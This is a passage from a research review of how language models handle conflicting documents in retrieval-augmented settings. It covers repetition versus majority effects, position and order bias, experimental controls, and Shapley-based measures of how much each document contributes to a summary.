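In a medical case, the conflict is one of granularity if one line of reasoning ends in a broad syndrome and another in the specific infection behind it, since both diagnoses can be right. The conflict is inferential if one line goes wrong halfway and reaches a false diagnosis. The first three types in the table require a model to find the right answer, while the others require it to write a summary that uses the documents evenly.

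About 30% of the items include new material, such as opposing evidence that GPT-5 wrote in the style of a research abstract. The correct answers came from the original dataset or from people, never from GPT-5. Two annotators independently checked every item where the new material could change the answer. The researchers checked a 30% sample of the items where a change was unlikely, and spot-checked 10% of the unaltered items.

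This is more careful labelling than most sets receive, but the mixture creates its own artifact because the types also differ in source, number of documents and difficulty of detection. Models scored highest on temporal conflicts and lowest on inferential ones, but this may not mean that they handle dates better than faulty reasoning, since the inferential items also have more than twice as many documents on average and many come from medical or formal-logic datasets. Yang and colleagues also criticise sets built by entity replacement, naming ConflictBank as an example, but use it as a source for both misinformation and temporal items, so ContextConflict may retain some of the same weakness.

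### The controls and what they cost

A fixed document order can make a preference for position look like a preference for truth. Assefa and Cho encountered this problem in FaithEval, a test set from Salesforce. In its conflicting items, the first document always has the original answer and the second has the altered one. A model that copied from the first document would seem truthful every time, and a signal inside the network that tracked position could be mistaken for one that tracked truth.

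Assefa and Cho therefore recorded which document the model answered from instead of whether it was right, and ran the items in both orders. But swapping the order has drawbacks. In the original order, each of the 500 answers could be traced to a single document, but after the swap only 381 could. Their later test of changing the model's choice used 100 questions with traceable answers in both orders, which probably favours clear-cut cases. Averaging over both orders also doesn't match real search pipelines, which show documents in one order, usually by relevance.

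Closed-book checks and fictional entities are two ways to control for what the model already knows. A closed-book check asks the model each question without the documents and removes those it can already answer. In one of Assefa and Cho's pools, a very small model failed to produce either document's answer for 1,131 of 1,386 items. For a larger model, the same check would leave mainly obscure questions, unlike the popular topics that people often ask about. The check can also miss partial knowledge, because a model may fail to recall a name but still recognize it in a document. Fictional entities handle this better, but they exclude the common situation in which a model knows something about the subject and has to weigh it against the documents.

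A model shown two conflicting documents might be responding to the presence of two documents rather than to the conflict. To rule this out, Assefa and Cho compared conflicting pairs with matched pairs that agreed. On 100 checked items, they showed the model two identical copies of one document, then each document alone, and in a separate run a document with its paraphrase. The paraphrase matters because repeating a document word for word is itself unusual. These comparisons isolate the effect of disagreement, but only on a small, curated set of short factual questions.

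Answer formats also need a control, because they can make a model appear to have a definite view when it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues calculated a model's confidence from the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" alone, as did Han and colleagues. In a hypothetical case, a model gives "YES" a probability of 0.06 and "NO" 0.02, and spreads the other 0.92 over tokens that might begin a longer, hedged reply. When the two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the model appears to be 75% confident in "yes". Naphade's prompt for collecting probabilities told models that the figures for "Yes" and "No" must sum to 1, which left no way to say that the evidence was insufficient.

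Adding an "Uncertain" option, as in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, solves part of the problem, but few users give an assistant a list of permitted answers, and the option may itself prompt a model to hedge. Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use, but each reply must then be classified as hedging or picking a side. In large tests, another language model usually does this. When Assefa and Cho gave 13 borderline replies to three such judges, all three agreed on only five.

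## Repeated claims

A search for the premiere date of Prison Break might return three pages that all give May 30. Three writers may have checked the date separately, the search engine may have returned the same page three times, or two of the pages may paraphrase the third. Only separate checks add evidence, and a paraphrase is harder to recognise than a copy.

A model shows a majority effect when it favours a claim because more separate sources assert it, and a repetition bias when it favours a claim because the same text appears more than once. The two are easy to confuse because each added source usually repeats the claim. Early experiments changed the number of sources and the number of statements together.

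### Adding documents to one side

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* gave models two to four documents and varied how many supported the model's prior answer. The documents included text written by language models, Wikipedia passages and facts from human annotators, and ChatGPT wrote more when one side had too few. The table gives the memorization ratio on PopQA, the share of answers that matched the prior answer among those that matched either side. The column headings give the number of documents supporting the prior answer, out of the total.

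| Model | 0 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 30.0% | 43.0% | 63.3% | 86.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 75.4% | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6% | 34.6% | 58.4% | 65.1% | 83.7% | 91.7% |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0% | 21.6% | 58.4% | 62.9% | 72.9% | 96.0% |

All four models mostly chose the side with more documents, except that GPT-4 kept its prior answer about half the time when two of three documents opposed it. The size of the effect varied considerably. Starting from one document on each side, adding a second opposing document lowered ChatGPT's ratio by 13 points, while adding a second supporting one raised it by 43. The same additions lowered Llama2-70B's ratio by 37 points and raised it by 15.

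ChatGPT kept its prior answer in 43.0% of cases with one document on each side and in 63.3% with two on each side. The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, but the added documents also differed in author and style, so the count was not the only thing that changed. On StrategyQA, the set of true-or-false questions, ChatGPT showed no such rise (50.0% and 48.9%).

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, found a similar effect and called it "majority rule". They gave LLaMA2 7B sets of 5, 10 or 20 passages for questions from Natural Questions, and varied the ratio of truthful to misleading passages from 2:0 to 0:2. ChatGPT wrote the misleading passages. The model's answers moved towards whichever side had more passages. In a related test with equal numbers of truthful and misleading passages, five of the eight models gave answers that shared more of their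 words with the misleading passages. Something other than the count must have caused this, possibly that ChatGPT had written those passages to answer the question.

GroupQA shows the same tendency on real web text, though less precisely. When given all the documents for a question, the four main models in Naphade's study gave the answer supported by more documents on 68–73% of questions. Some of those answers would have matched anyway, because the model already favored that side before seeing the documents.

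Repeated sentences also influence models when they are part of a long text. Östling and Kurfalı summarise their experiments from 2025, in which they inserted contradictory sentences into a long text and asked models to retrieve the information. Models tended to rely more on the repeated sentences.

None of these experiments can separate a majority effect from a repetition bias. In the Jin experiment, a second passage supporting an answer adds a source and also repeats the answer, so a model that counted sources would behave the same as one that responded to recurring words. ChatGPT also wrote many of the passages on request, which makes them more like variations by one author than independent reports.

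### One more source or one more copy

Schuster and colleagues separated the two with their tables about fictional entities. In the starting prompt, a government agency's table gives one value and a social media user's table gives another. Without repetition, models preferred government sources most and social media users least, so a switch to the user's value would show a strong effect. The researchers then strengthened the user's side in three different ways:

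- Two identical tables appear, each under a different username.
- One table appears, with both usernames in its header.
- The same user's table appears twice.

Every prompt includes the government table, and the researchers averaged over every order of the tables and of the answer options. They measured how much adding the extra copy or the extra name to a prompt changed the model's preference between the sources. The figures below are averages over 13 open-weight models, in percentage points.

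| | User's table shown once | User's table shown twice |
|---|---|---|
| One username | starting point | 30.04 |
| Two usernames | 6.17 | 33.90 |

Printing the table a second time under the same username moved the preference by 30.04 points, and putting a second username on the extra copy added another 3.86. In the reverse order, putting a second username on a single table moved the preference by 6.17 points, and printing that table again added 27.73. The extra copy therefore accounts for 82–89% of the full shift of 33.90 points, depending on which change comes first, and the extra source accounts for the remaining 11–18%.

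All 13 models switched to the user's value when the table appeared twice, whether under one name or two. When one table carried two names, they still preferred the government source. The researchers report the size of each change but not its direction, so if the second name moved some models towards the government table, 6.17 overstates how much an extra source helped.

Whether 6 points is too little for a second source depends on how reliable the sources are. Suppose that the government agency is right 90% of the time and each user 60%, that their errors are independent, and that only two values are possible. If one user contradicts the agency, the user's value has a 14% probability of being correct. A second user who agrees with the first raises this to 20%, a gain of about 6 points. If each user is right 70% of the time, the probability rises from 21% to 38%, a gain of 17 points. Two users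 with identical tables might also have copied from each other, which would be a reason to give the second less weight. But no level of reliability justifies a shift of 30 points when the same user's table appears twice.

A second username in a header is also a small addition to the prompt, whereas a second table doubles the text on that side. The small effect of an extra name could therefore mean that models discount a second anonymous user, or that the name barely affects their computation. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

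Without repetition, most models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available", but repeating the unsourced table usually reversed this preference. Gemma-3-4B preferred the government table to the unsourced one by an average of 29.6 points, and repetition shifted this by 45.9 points, leaving a preference of about 16 points for the unsourced table. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, so a named source seems to reduce the effect of repetition.

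This is the clearest evidence that repeating text can determine which of several conflicting documents a model chooses. It covers one extra word-for-word copy of a table that contains no arguments.

### Paraphrases against distinct documents

Software can easily remove exact copies of a document, but paraphrases are harder to remove. For 200 randomly chosen GroupQA questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten documents that all opposed its prior answer. These were either documents from different web pages or paraphrases of a single document. The study instructed a GPT-4o model to write the paraphrases with exactly the same meaning but significantly different wording.

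| Model | Flip rate, distinct | Flip rate, paraphrased | Flip threshold, distinct | Flip threshold, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers in all four models, by 6.4 to 11.9 points. With 200 questions per rate, the difference between two independent rates has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, which is larger than the gaps for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B. The difference is probably real, because both conditions used the same questions, which should narrow the margin, and all four gaps are in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

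In Naphade's curves for Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents have more effect than paraphrases when there are only one or two, but paraphrases overtake them as more are added. When the model's answer did change, it took an average of 1.27 distinct documents or 1.67 paraphrases, so the flip thresholds alone seem to favor distinct documents.

Both results can hold at once because the threshold is averaged only over questions whose answers changed. In a made-up set of ten questions, distinct documents might flip five answers with the first document and one more with the third, for a total of six and a threshold of 8/6, or 1.33. Paraphrases might flip four answers with the first document and one more with each of the next three, for a total of seven and a threshold of 13/7, or 1.86. The paraphrases have a higher threshold partly because they eventually flip an answer that the distinct documents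 never do.

The thresholds are therefore a poor guide to how many documents it takes to change a model's answer to a typical question. Depending on the model, between a third and two fifths of answers stayed the same even when the model was given every distinct opposing document. Most of the rest changed with only one or two documents.

### Other explanations for the paraphrase result

Naphade concludes that models favor repetition over independent evidence and compares this to the illusory truth effect in people. At least four other explanations could account for some or all of the difference.

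The distinct documents may have been poor evidence, since most documents in GroupQA are weak. Repeating the experiment with strong documents would show whether this affected the result, but GroupQA has only 394 strong "No" documents for 1,635 questions, so most questions have none and few can have several.

The paraphrases may also have been easier to follow than raw web text, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference in GroupQA. For Llama-3.1-70B, paraphrases were behind with a single document, when neither condition contains any repetition and clearer prose should have put them ahead. Schuster and colleagues also found a large effect with exact copies, which involve no rewriting. Clearer prose may still have added to the difference in GroupQA, particularly for the other three models.

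The distinct documents may have run out. GroupQA has on average 4.5 "Yes" paragraphs and 4.7 "No" paragraphs per question, well short of ten for either side, while a model can write any number of paraphrases. If the paraphrased sets were longer on many questions, some of the extra flips may have come from having more opposing text. This is possible even though flips took few documents on average. Paraphrases flipped 69.8% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, and if the extra 6.9 points all came at the sixth document, the average could still be 1.67 if the other flips took about 1.2 documents each. The crossover in the model's curves suggests that some of the advantage came before the sixth document.

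Finally, the experiment tests conflict between documents and the model's memory. Every document contradicts the model's prior answer, so the model never has to choose between documents. When the documents are a set of paraphrases, they conflict only with what the model learned in training.

Naphade also ran a second version of the experiment that began with one document for each side and then added more to one of them. Answers were considerably more stable, and it took more documents to change them. The effect of paraphrases levelled off faster, while distinct documents kept more of their influence. This pattern held consistently only for Llama-3.1-70B. In the smaller models, paraphrases were still stronger on average in some settings. The finding that paraphrases beat distinct evidence is therefore weakest when documents disagree with each other, which is the case most relevant here.

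This result is compatible with that of Schuster and colleagues, who found a strong repetition bias in the same model, Llama-3.1-70B, with prompts that always contained a conflict between documents. A model can give a copy far too much weight and still give a new document more. Schuster and colleagues compared a table shown twice with the same table shown once, and found that the copy adds influence when it should add none. Naphade compared rewordings of one document with additional documents, which should add influence.

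### When an extra copy changes everything, and when it changes nothing

Two studies of conflict with memory report opposite results for word-for-word repetition. *Memory vs. Context?* tested the Pythia models, a family of open models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, on 2,000 prompts. Each prompt stated a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, one, two, four or eight times, and then asked for the country's capital. The study scored each prompt by whether the model gave the false capital or the true one the higher probability.

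With one extra copy, every size of Pythia chose the false capital 85–97% of the time. Four or eight copies added little because the rate was already close to 100%. After a single statement, Pythia-2.8B answered with the false capital 29% of the time, though that figure comes from a related scoring method based on the generated text.

The jump came from repeating the claim itself, not from recurring sentence structure. When the researchers followed the false statement with similar sentences about the capitals of other countries, models of almost every size became less likely to give the false answer. But the Pythia models were also sensitive to changes unrelated to the evidence. Adding 128 tokens of text about plant biology between the statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers from 29% to 93%, about as much as an extra copy might. The 85–97% figure therefore applies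 to one prompt format in models whose answers change easily.

In the translation study (*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*), Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave nine models false definitions of familiar Mandarin nouns, for instance that the word for "programmer" means "apple", and asked them to translate a sentence containing the word into English. The definition appeared between the task instruction and the sentence, either once or several times in a row. The table gives the share of translations that used the new meaning.

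| Copies in a row | Translations using the new meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.07% |
| 2 | 75.48% |
| 3 | 73.23% |
| 5 | 71.65% |

Extra copies made almost no difference. With five copies, the share fell in seven of the nine models and rose by about one point in the other two, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B.

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested five open models and GPT-5.2 with passages that contradicted answers each model had consistently given beforehand. One version of each passage explained the contradiction, and another repeated the original passage until it was about as long. When the instructions told models to answer only from the passage, repetition raised accuracy at least as much as the explanation did. When the instructions told them to ignore the passage and use their own knowledge, the explanation led them away from the right answer more than repetition did. Whenever the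 context contained both answers, the remaining errors tended towards the one that appeared more often.

Sun and colleagues included the repeated passage to control for length, but had no condition with an equal amount of neutral text. Unrelated prose affected some Pythia models, so part of the gain could come from a longer context. Still, their results suggest that repeating a passage can sway a model as much as adding a reason, which makes the translation result look like the exception.

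Several differences might account for it. The comparison below sets out the main ones for the three studies that added exactly one copy.

| | What recurs | What opposes it | Result of one extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | A table from one user | A government agency's table | Preference moves 30.04 points |
| *Memory vs. Context?* | A one-sentence false fact | The model's memory | False answer chosen 85–97% of the time |
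| Wu and colleagues | A definition of one word | The model's memory | Share rises from 75.07% to 75.48% |

The kind of conflict can't explain why the capital and translation experiments had different results, because both set a false statement against the model's memory. A lack of room for improvement can't explain the translation result either. Some models already used the new meaning nearly every time (97.97% of cases for Gemma-3-27B), but DeepSeek-LLM-7B did so in only 24.65%, and arranging the same prompts differently raised the average well above 75%.

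The tasks themselves differ more. In the capital experiment, the repeated sentence contains nearly the same words as the question, so a model that continues the pattern will produce the false capital. A translation has no such pattern. The model has to write a whole English sentence in which the new meaning is a single word, and in half of the prompts the rest of the sentence suits the familiar meaning better. Sentences that suited the new meaning raised its use from 64.29% to 85.86%, far more than any number of adjacent copies did. A definition may also work more like an instruction than a report of a fact, in which case stating it once would be enough.

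The models also differ. Pythia models are trained only to predict the next piece of text, not to follow instructions, whereas Wu and colleagues gave their models an explicit task. This cannot be the whole explanation, because all the models in the Schuster study were trained to follow instructions and still favoured the repeated table.

The position of the copies mattered more than their number. Wu and colleagues also placed one copy of the definition before the task instruction and one after the sentence to be translated. This arrangement raised the share of translations using the new meaning from 75.48%, with two copies in a row, to 86.56%, and the share rose in all nine models. It rose even when the prompt told the model to ignore any new definition, from 61.94% to 77.83%. Adding a third copy in the middle gave 85.24%, no improvement. Placing one copy between the instruction and the sentence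 and another after the sentence gave 84.22%. All three arrangements end with a copy after the sentence, immediately before the model starts to write, so the gain may come more from that position than from the repetition.

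## The order and position of the documents

In the translation experiment, a definition had the most effect when a copy of it came last, just before the model began to write. That looks like recency, a tendency to favour text shown last. Researchers who swap the order of two contradictory documents more often find primacy, a tendency to favour the one shown first. The size of the effect varies widely between models, and a few models show no clear preference or favour the document shown last.

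### Finding an answer and choosing between answers

The best-known research on position tests how well models find an answer rather than how they choose between contradictory ones. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues put one passage containing the answer among others that did not, and varied its position in the prompt. Models with about 13 billion parameters or more did best when the passage came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. The smaller Llama-2-7B did better only when the passage came at the end.

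In that test, a wrong answer means that the model failed to find or use the one useful passage. When two pages give different dates for the same event, a model that finds both dates still has to choose between them. A model could therefore be perfect at finding answers and still choose between conflicting ones based on their position.

Newer models do not always follow the U-shaped curve either. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on open models that read both images and text. Each question was about something in a photograph, such as who operates the railway station it shows. The prompt contained ten Wikipedia passages: one with the answer, and nine that lacked it but that a search system had ranked highly. The researchers moved the passage with the answer and kept the others in the same order.

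Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 32.3% when it was in the middle and 28.6% when it came last. Across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions, accuracy was 16 to 26 percentage points higher when the right passage came first than when it came last. The gap was still 10.5 points for a model with 32 billion parameters. Removing the photographs did not shrink the gap, so the effect seems to come from how these models handle text.

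Many of the errors were answers copied from a neighbouring passage. To find out which passages the model copied from, the researchers put the right passage last and reversed the order of the other nine, so that the one the search system had ranked lowest came first. Qwen2.5-VL-7B took its wrong answer from that first passage 73 times, and from the highest-ranked of the nine, now in ninth place, only 7 times.

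Irrelevant text lowers accuracy much less when it contains no competing answer. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of filler and asked small models for the code. When the filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly at least 96% of the time. When the filler was sentences in the same format, some of which stated a different code for the river, it gave the expected code 11–21% of the time at lengths of 8,000 tokens and above.

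In contexts of up to about 2,000 tokens, the five models gave the expected code 97–100% of the time when no sentence contradicted it, and 25–52% of the time when at least one did. Sentences about the codes of other things made little difference. Nothing in the prompt marks one of the river's codes as the right one, so with one contradicting sentence, even a perfect reader would match the expected code only half the time. The experiment therefore measures how the models choose between codes as well as whether they can find them. Liu did not analyse the order of the conflicting sentences.

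### The same two health pages in both orders

Han and colleagues tested the effect of order directly, using the 920 pairs of web pages in HealthContradict, the set of yes-or-no health questions. They ran six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on every pair twice, once with the correct page first and once with it last. The prompt gave the question and then the two pages, without numbering them or describing them as ranked.

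The table gives accuracy in each order and the share of answers that flipped. The last two columns, calculated here from the study's figures, give the share of pairs on which the model answered from the first page in both orders and the share on which it answered from the second page in both orders.

| Model | Correct page first | Correct page last | Flipped | First page both times | Second page both times |
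|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 61.5% | 25.1% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Meditron3-8B | 78.5% | 71.3% | 16.5% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 84.7% | 65.3% | 25.2% | 22.3% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.6% | 72.9% | 16.7% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% | 75.9% | 16.5% | 15.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.6% | 81.5% | 11.4% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean | 82.5% | 71.4% | 18.6% | 14.8% | 3.8% |

The derivation works because there are only two possible answers. An answer that flips must be right in one order and wrong in the other. If it is right when the correct page comes first and wrong when that page comes last, the model has sided with the first page both times. In the reverse case, it has sided with the second page both times. Let F and S be the shares of pairs in these two groups. Together they make up the flip rate, and the difference between them is the gap in accuracy:

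F + S = 18.6

F − S = 82.5 − 71.4 = 11.1

Swapping the order of the two pages changed the model's answer on 18.6% of pairs. The answer followed the page shown first on 14.85% of pairs, about four in five of those changes, and the page shown second on 3.75%. On the other 81.4%, the model gave the same answer in both orders, so either the content of the pages or the answer it would have given without them outweighed position.

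Without any documents, the models averaged 82.4% accuracy. Adding two contradictory pages left accuracy unchanged when the correct page came first and lowered it by 11 points when the incorrect page came first. In a real pipeline, the correct page isn't known in advance, so the average over both orders, about 77%, is the fairer figure. On average, then, these models did worse with a conflicting pair than with no documents, although the correct page alone raised accuracy to 91.6%.

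A model's confidence does not show whether the order of the documents decided its answer. One test question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol, and the correct answer is yes. One page recommends workouts for people with poor cholesterol numbers, and the other says that exercise does not directly lower cholesterol. When the page recommending workouts came first, Qwen3-8B answered yes with a probability that rounds to 1.000. When the order was reversed, it answered no with the same rounded probability. Across the six models, average confidence was only about one point lower when the incorrect page came first.

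Many of these pairs share a question, so the exact figures may differ on new questions. But all six models were more accurate with the correct page first, which is good evidence that open models of this size favor the page that comes first on yes-or-no questions.

Qwen3.5-9B is the exception in this group. Its gap of 2.1 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), even though the test treats all the pairs as independent. Swapping the pages still changed more than one answer in ten, but the flips towards the first page nearly cancelled those towards the second. When the model saw only the incorrect page, its accuracy fell from 87.2% to 36.5%, the largest drop among the six models, so its small gap was not due to ignoring the documents.

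### A smaller effect in GroupQA

Naphade gave models one GroupQA document for each side and compared how often they kept their prior answers with the documents in each order. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its prior answer when the document supporting it came first, and the difference was in the same direction for all the models. The 3.5 points can be roughly compared with the 11.1 points in the health test, since both are differences between two orders of the same documents.

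The smaller effect could have several causes. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than the models in the health test, and receiving documents hardly changed its answers, whatever the order, so position could make little difference. The GroupQA documents are single paragraphs, while the health pages average more than 2,000 words. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these matters.

### How much of a summary comes from each document

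A yes-or-no answer shows which document the model followed, but a summary can draw on several documents to different degrees. Yang and colleagues measured each document's contribution on the parts of ContextConflict where a good answer should use all the documents. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants who produced it.

The calculation starts from the finished summary. A separate small model, Llama-3.2-1B, acts as the scorer. It receives some subset S of the documents, and the researchers record the average log-probability per token that it assigns to the summary. This value, v(S), is higher when the documents in S make the summary easier to predict. They repeat this for every possible subset, including the empty one. A document's contribution is the average rise in v when it joins a subset:

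φᵢ = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / [n · C(n−1, |S|)]

The sum runs over all subsets S that leave out document i, n is the number of documents, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets the same size as S. Dividing by C(n−1, |S|) gives each subset size equal weight.

In a made-up case with two documents, v is −2.0 with no documents, −1.0 with only the first, −1.6 with only the second and −0.8 with both. The first document raises v by 1.0 when added to nothing and by 0.8 when added to the second, so its contribution is the average, 0.9. The second raises v by 0.4 when added to nothing and by 0.2 when added to the first, so its contribution is 0.3. The two contributions add up to 1.2, the whole rise from −2.0 to −0.8. Dividing each by 1.2 gives shares of 75% and 25%. If a contribution is negative, the researchers set it to zero before working out the shares.

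The balance score then summarises how uneven the shares are. It is a version of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

Balance = Σ (2i − n − 1) · p₍ᵢ₎ / (n − 1)

Here p₍₁₎ to p₍ₙ₎ are the shares sorted from smallest to largest. With two documents, the score is the larger share minus the smaller, so the made-up case scores 0.5, or 50 on the study's percentage scale. On that scale, 0 means equal shares and 100 means that one document supplied everything.

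The table gives the first document's average share for Llama-3.1-8B. The third column is a rough benchmark, 100% divided by the average number of documents. The last column gives the result after the researchers shuffled the documents.

| Type of conflict | Average documents | Equal share | First document, original order | First document, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 2.94 | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% |
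| Granularity | 5.36 | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% |
| Perspective | 4.48 | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% |

The 69.0% looks extreme partly because the ambiguity items have few documents. Relative to an equal share, the first document's lead is about the same for granularity. The shuffled column better measures the effect of position, because the dataset's original order might put the easiest or most detailed document first. In the ambiguity items, shuffling lowered the first document's share by 10 points but left it far above 34%. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, also drew mostly on the first document after shuffling, with 55.2% in the ambiguity items.

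Shuffling the documents cannot remove a model's preference for the first slot. It only changes which document benefits. Over many questions, that prevents the same source from always benefiting, but each individual summary still favors whichever document comes first. Yang and colleagues describe shuffling as a remedy that failed, and adjust the model's internal activations instead.

The ambiguity items are also weak evidence about how models choose between contradictory claims. One asks what Peter Cusack is known for and supplies a paragraph about a musician and another about a rugby league player, both with that name. Both paragraphs are true, so the model does not have to reject either. A high share for the first document means the answer is mostly about the first man. One of the study's prompts also asked for an answer of two or three sentences, which leaves little room for a third person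 of the same name. The perspective items, such as whether to extend the school day, are closer to a real disagreement. On these, the first document still supplied about twice as much of the answer after shuffling as it would have if all the documents had contributed equally.

The method may introduce error because its scorer is also a language model that reads the documents in order and may favour the first. Replacing the scorer changed the scores substantially but left the ranking of the tested models almost the same. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's balance score on ambiguity items was 41.5 with the default scorer and 27.7 with Gemma-2B. Two people also rated how much each document had contributed to 108 summaries. The method agreed with them only moderately, about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of about 0.5 in each case).

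Across seven models, balance scores on the ambiguity items ranged from 20.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 41.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. With two documents, a score of 20.5 would correspond to shares of about 60% and 40%. The score does not depend on position, so a summary taken entirely from the last document would score 100, as would one taken entirely from the first. A separate breakdown by position links the imbalance to the first slot.

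### A test in which position made no difference

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, found that the first document had no advantage from its position alone. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B ten retrieved passages per question and measured each passage's contribution with Shapley-style scores, based on the probabilities of the model that wrote the answer. The early passages contributed most when they were in the search system's order, but when the researchers shuffled them, the contributions spread evenly over all ten positions.

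They suggest that their passages, which averaged 50 to 90 words, kept the prompts short enough for the models to take in completely. The task may matter more, since the passages were ordinary search results rather than texts chosen because they conflicted. If only one or two of the ten are useful and the model finds them wherever they are, passages at every position will contribute equally on average. In the ambiguity items, where every document is relevant, the first one dominated even though there were only about three. A model can therefore find a useful passage anywhere in a short prompt and still favour the first of several useful ones.

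### When the last document wins

Some models also favour the last document when documents conflict. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, PaLM 2 and Llama-2-7B leaned towards the document shown last, while ChatGPT leaned towards the one shown first. Only GPT-4 in that study had no marked order effect. Llama-2-7B also favoured the end in *Lost in the Middle*, where there was only one answer to find, so the tendency seems to come from the model rather than from either test.

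A model's size does not predict whether it favours earlier or later documents. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B both have about 7 billion parameters but lean in opposite directions. The model family does not reliably predict this either. Llama-2-7B favoured the last document, while the later Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when the correct health page came first. The strength of the preference can also change between releases, from a gap of 15.2 points in Qwen3-8B to 2.1 points in Qwen3.5-9B.

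Even for one model, the effect of position can vary with the material. In *Lost at the End*, Qwen3-VL-8B did better on one set of photograph questions when the right passage came last than when it was in the middle, by 5.2 points with twenty passages. On a set of text-only questions, it did better with the passage in the middle than at the end, by 3.6 points. It did best on both sets when the passage came first. A model's size and developer don't reliably predict which position it favors, so finding out requires testing it with the documents in swapped order.

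### Proposed causes

Naphade suggests that early tokens act as an anchor for the rest of the answer, but did not test this. The idea draws on the attention sink, a known tendency of language models to give a lot of attention weight to the first few tokens of a prompt, whatever they contain. When a model processes a token, attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes.

An attention sink does not directly explain a preference for the first document, because the first document seldom begins the prompt. In the health test, the instruction and the question came before it. *Lost at the End* also tested whether being next to the photograph explained the first passage's advantage. The gap between first and last place was 16.5 points with the photograph before the passages and 18.6 points with it after them. The advantage seems to depend on being first in the list of passages.

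A further experiment in the same study found that first place has a particular advantage, rather than accuracy declining steadily with position. On 240 questions with two passages containing the answer, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.8% with one such passage in first place. Adding the second in last place gave 53.8%, a gain within the margin of error. With the two passages in fifth and last place, the model scored 41.7%, less than with a single passage in first place. The two passages were usually different parts of the same article, so the evidence was redundant.

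Attention could still be involved in a different way. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* measured how much attention the model gave the sentence containing the correct code. This attention explained 35–58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, whereas the length of the text explained 2–8%. The result is a correlation, since the study did not alter the attention to test its effect on the answer. It also does not explain why the first of two rival sentences should receive more attention.

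Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the first document can influence how they internally represent and interpret the second, but not the reverse. But Llama-2-7B has the same design and favours the last document, so this asymmetry alone cannot determine which document a model favours.

Training data are a plausible cause of the differences between models. Search results usually put the most relevant page first, and a model trained on many such examples could learn to rely on the first passage. *Lost at the End* tentatively suggests that the cause is instruction-training examples that contain a single passage or only the top result, and recommends spreading the correct answers over all positions, but it does not test this. *Lost in the Middle* is partial evidence against this explanation, because MPT-30B had a U-shaped curve both before and after instruction training. A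 direct test would train two copies of a model on the same examples, with the useful passage always first for one copy and in random positions for the other, and then run an order swap on both.

A prompt can also give the model a reason to favour the first document. Randl and colleagues told their models that the documents were "ranked from highest to lowest relevance". They kept this statement when they shuffled the passages, which made it false, and the models still used all positions evenly, so announcing a ranking does not always produce primacy. Primacy can also occur without an announced ranking, since the health prompt contained no such statement and its models still showed a gap of 11.1 points. The statement might still strengthen an existing preference, and comparing the same prompt with and without it could measure this effect.

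The position of the question does not explain primacy either. In the health prompt, the question came before the pages, so the first page was closest to it. Yang and colleagues put the question after the documents, so the last document was closest, but the first still contributed most.

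## Relevance, fluency and style of argument

When researchers show every pair of documents in both orders to cancel out the effect of position, models still choose some documents far more often than others that support the same answer. The cause must be in the text. One page may present better evidence, or it may only word the same claim in a way that makes the model more likely to choose it.

### How often a document wins

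Wan and colleagues measured this with a win rate on ConflictingQA, their set of yes-or-no questions with web paragraphs for both answers. Each prompt contained one "Yes" paragraph and one "No" paragraph, and told the model to answer using only those texts. A paragraph wins if the model gives its answer:

win rate(p) = (1/|O|) Σ 1[answer to q, given p and o, is the answer p supports]

Here q is the question, O is the set of paragraphs that oppose p, the sum runs over every o in O, and 1[...] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran each pair in both orders and required at least five opponents. In a made-up case, a paragraph arguing that aspartame is safe is paired with five opponents in both orders, giving ten runs. If the model answers "safe" in seven of them, the win rate is 70%.

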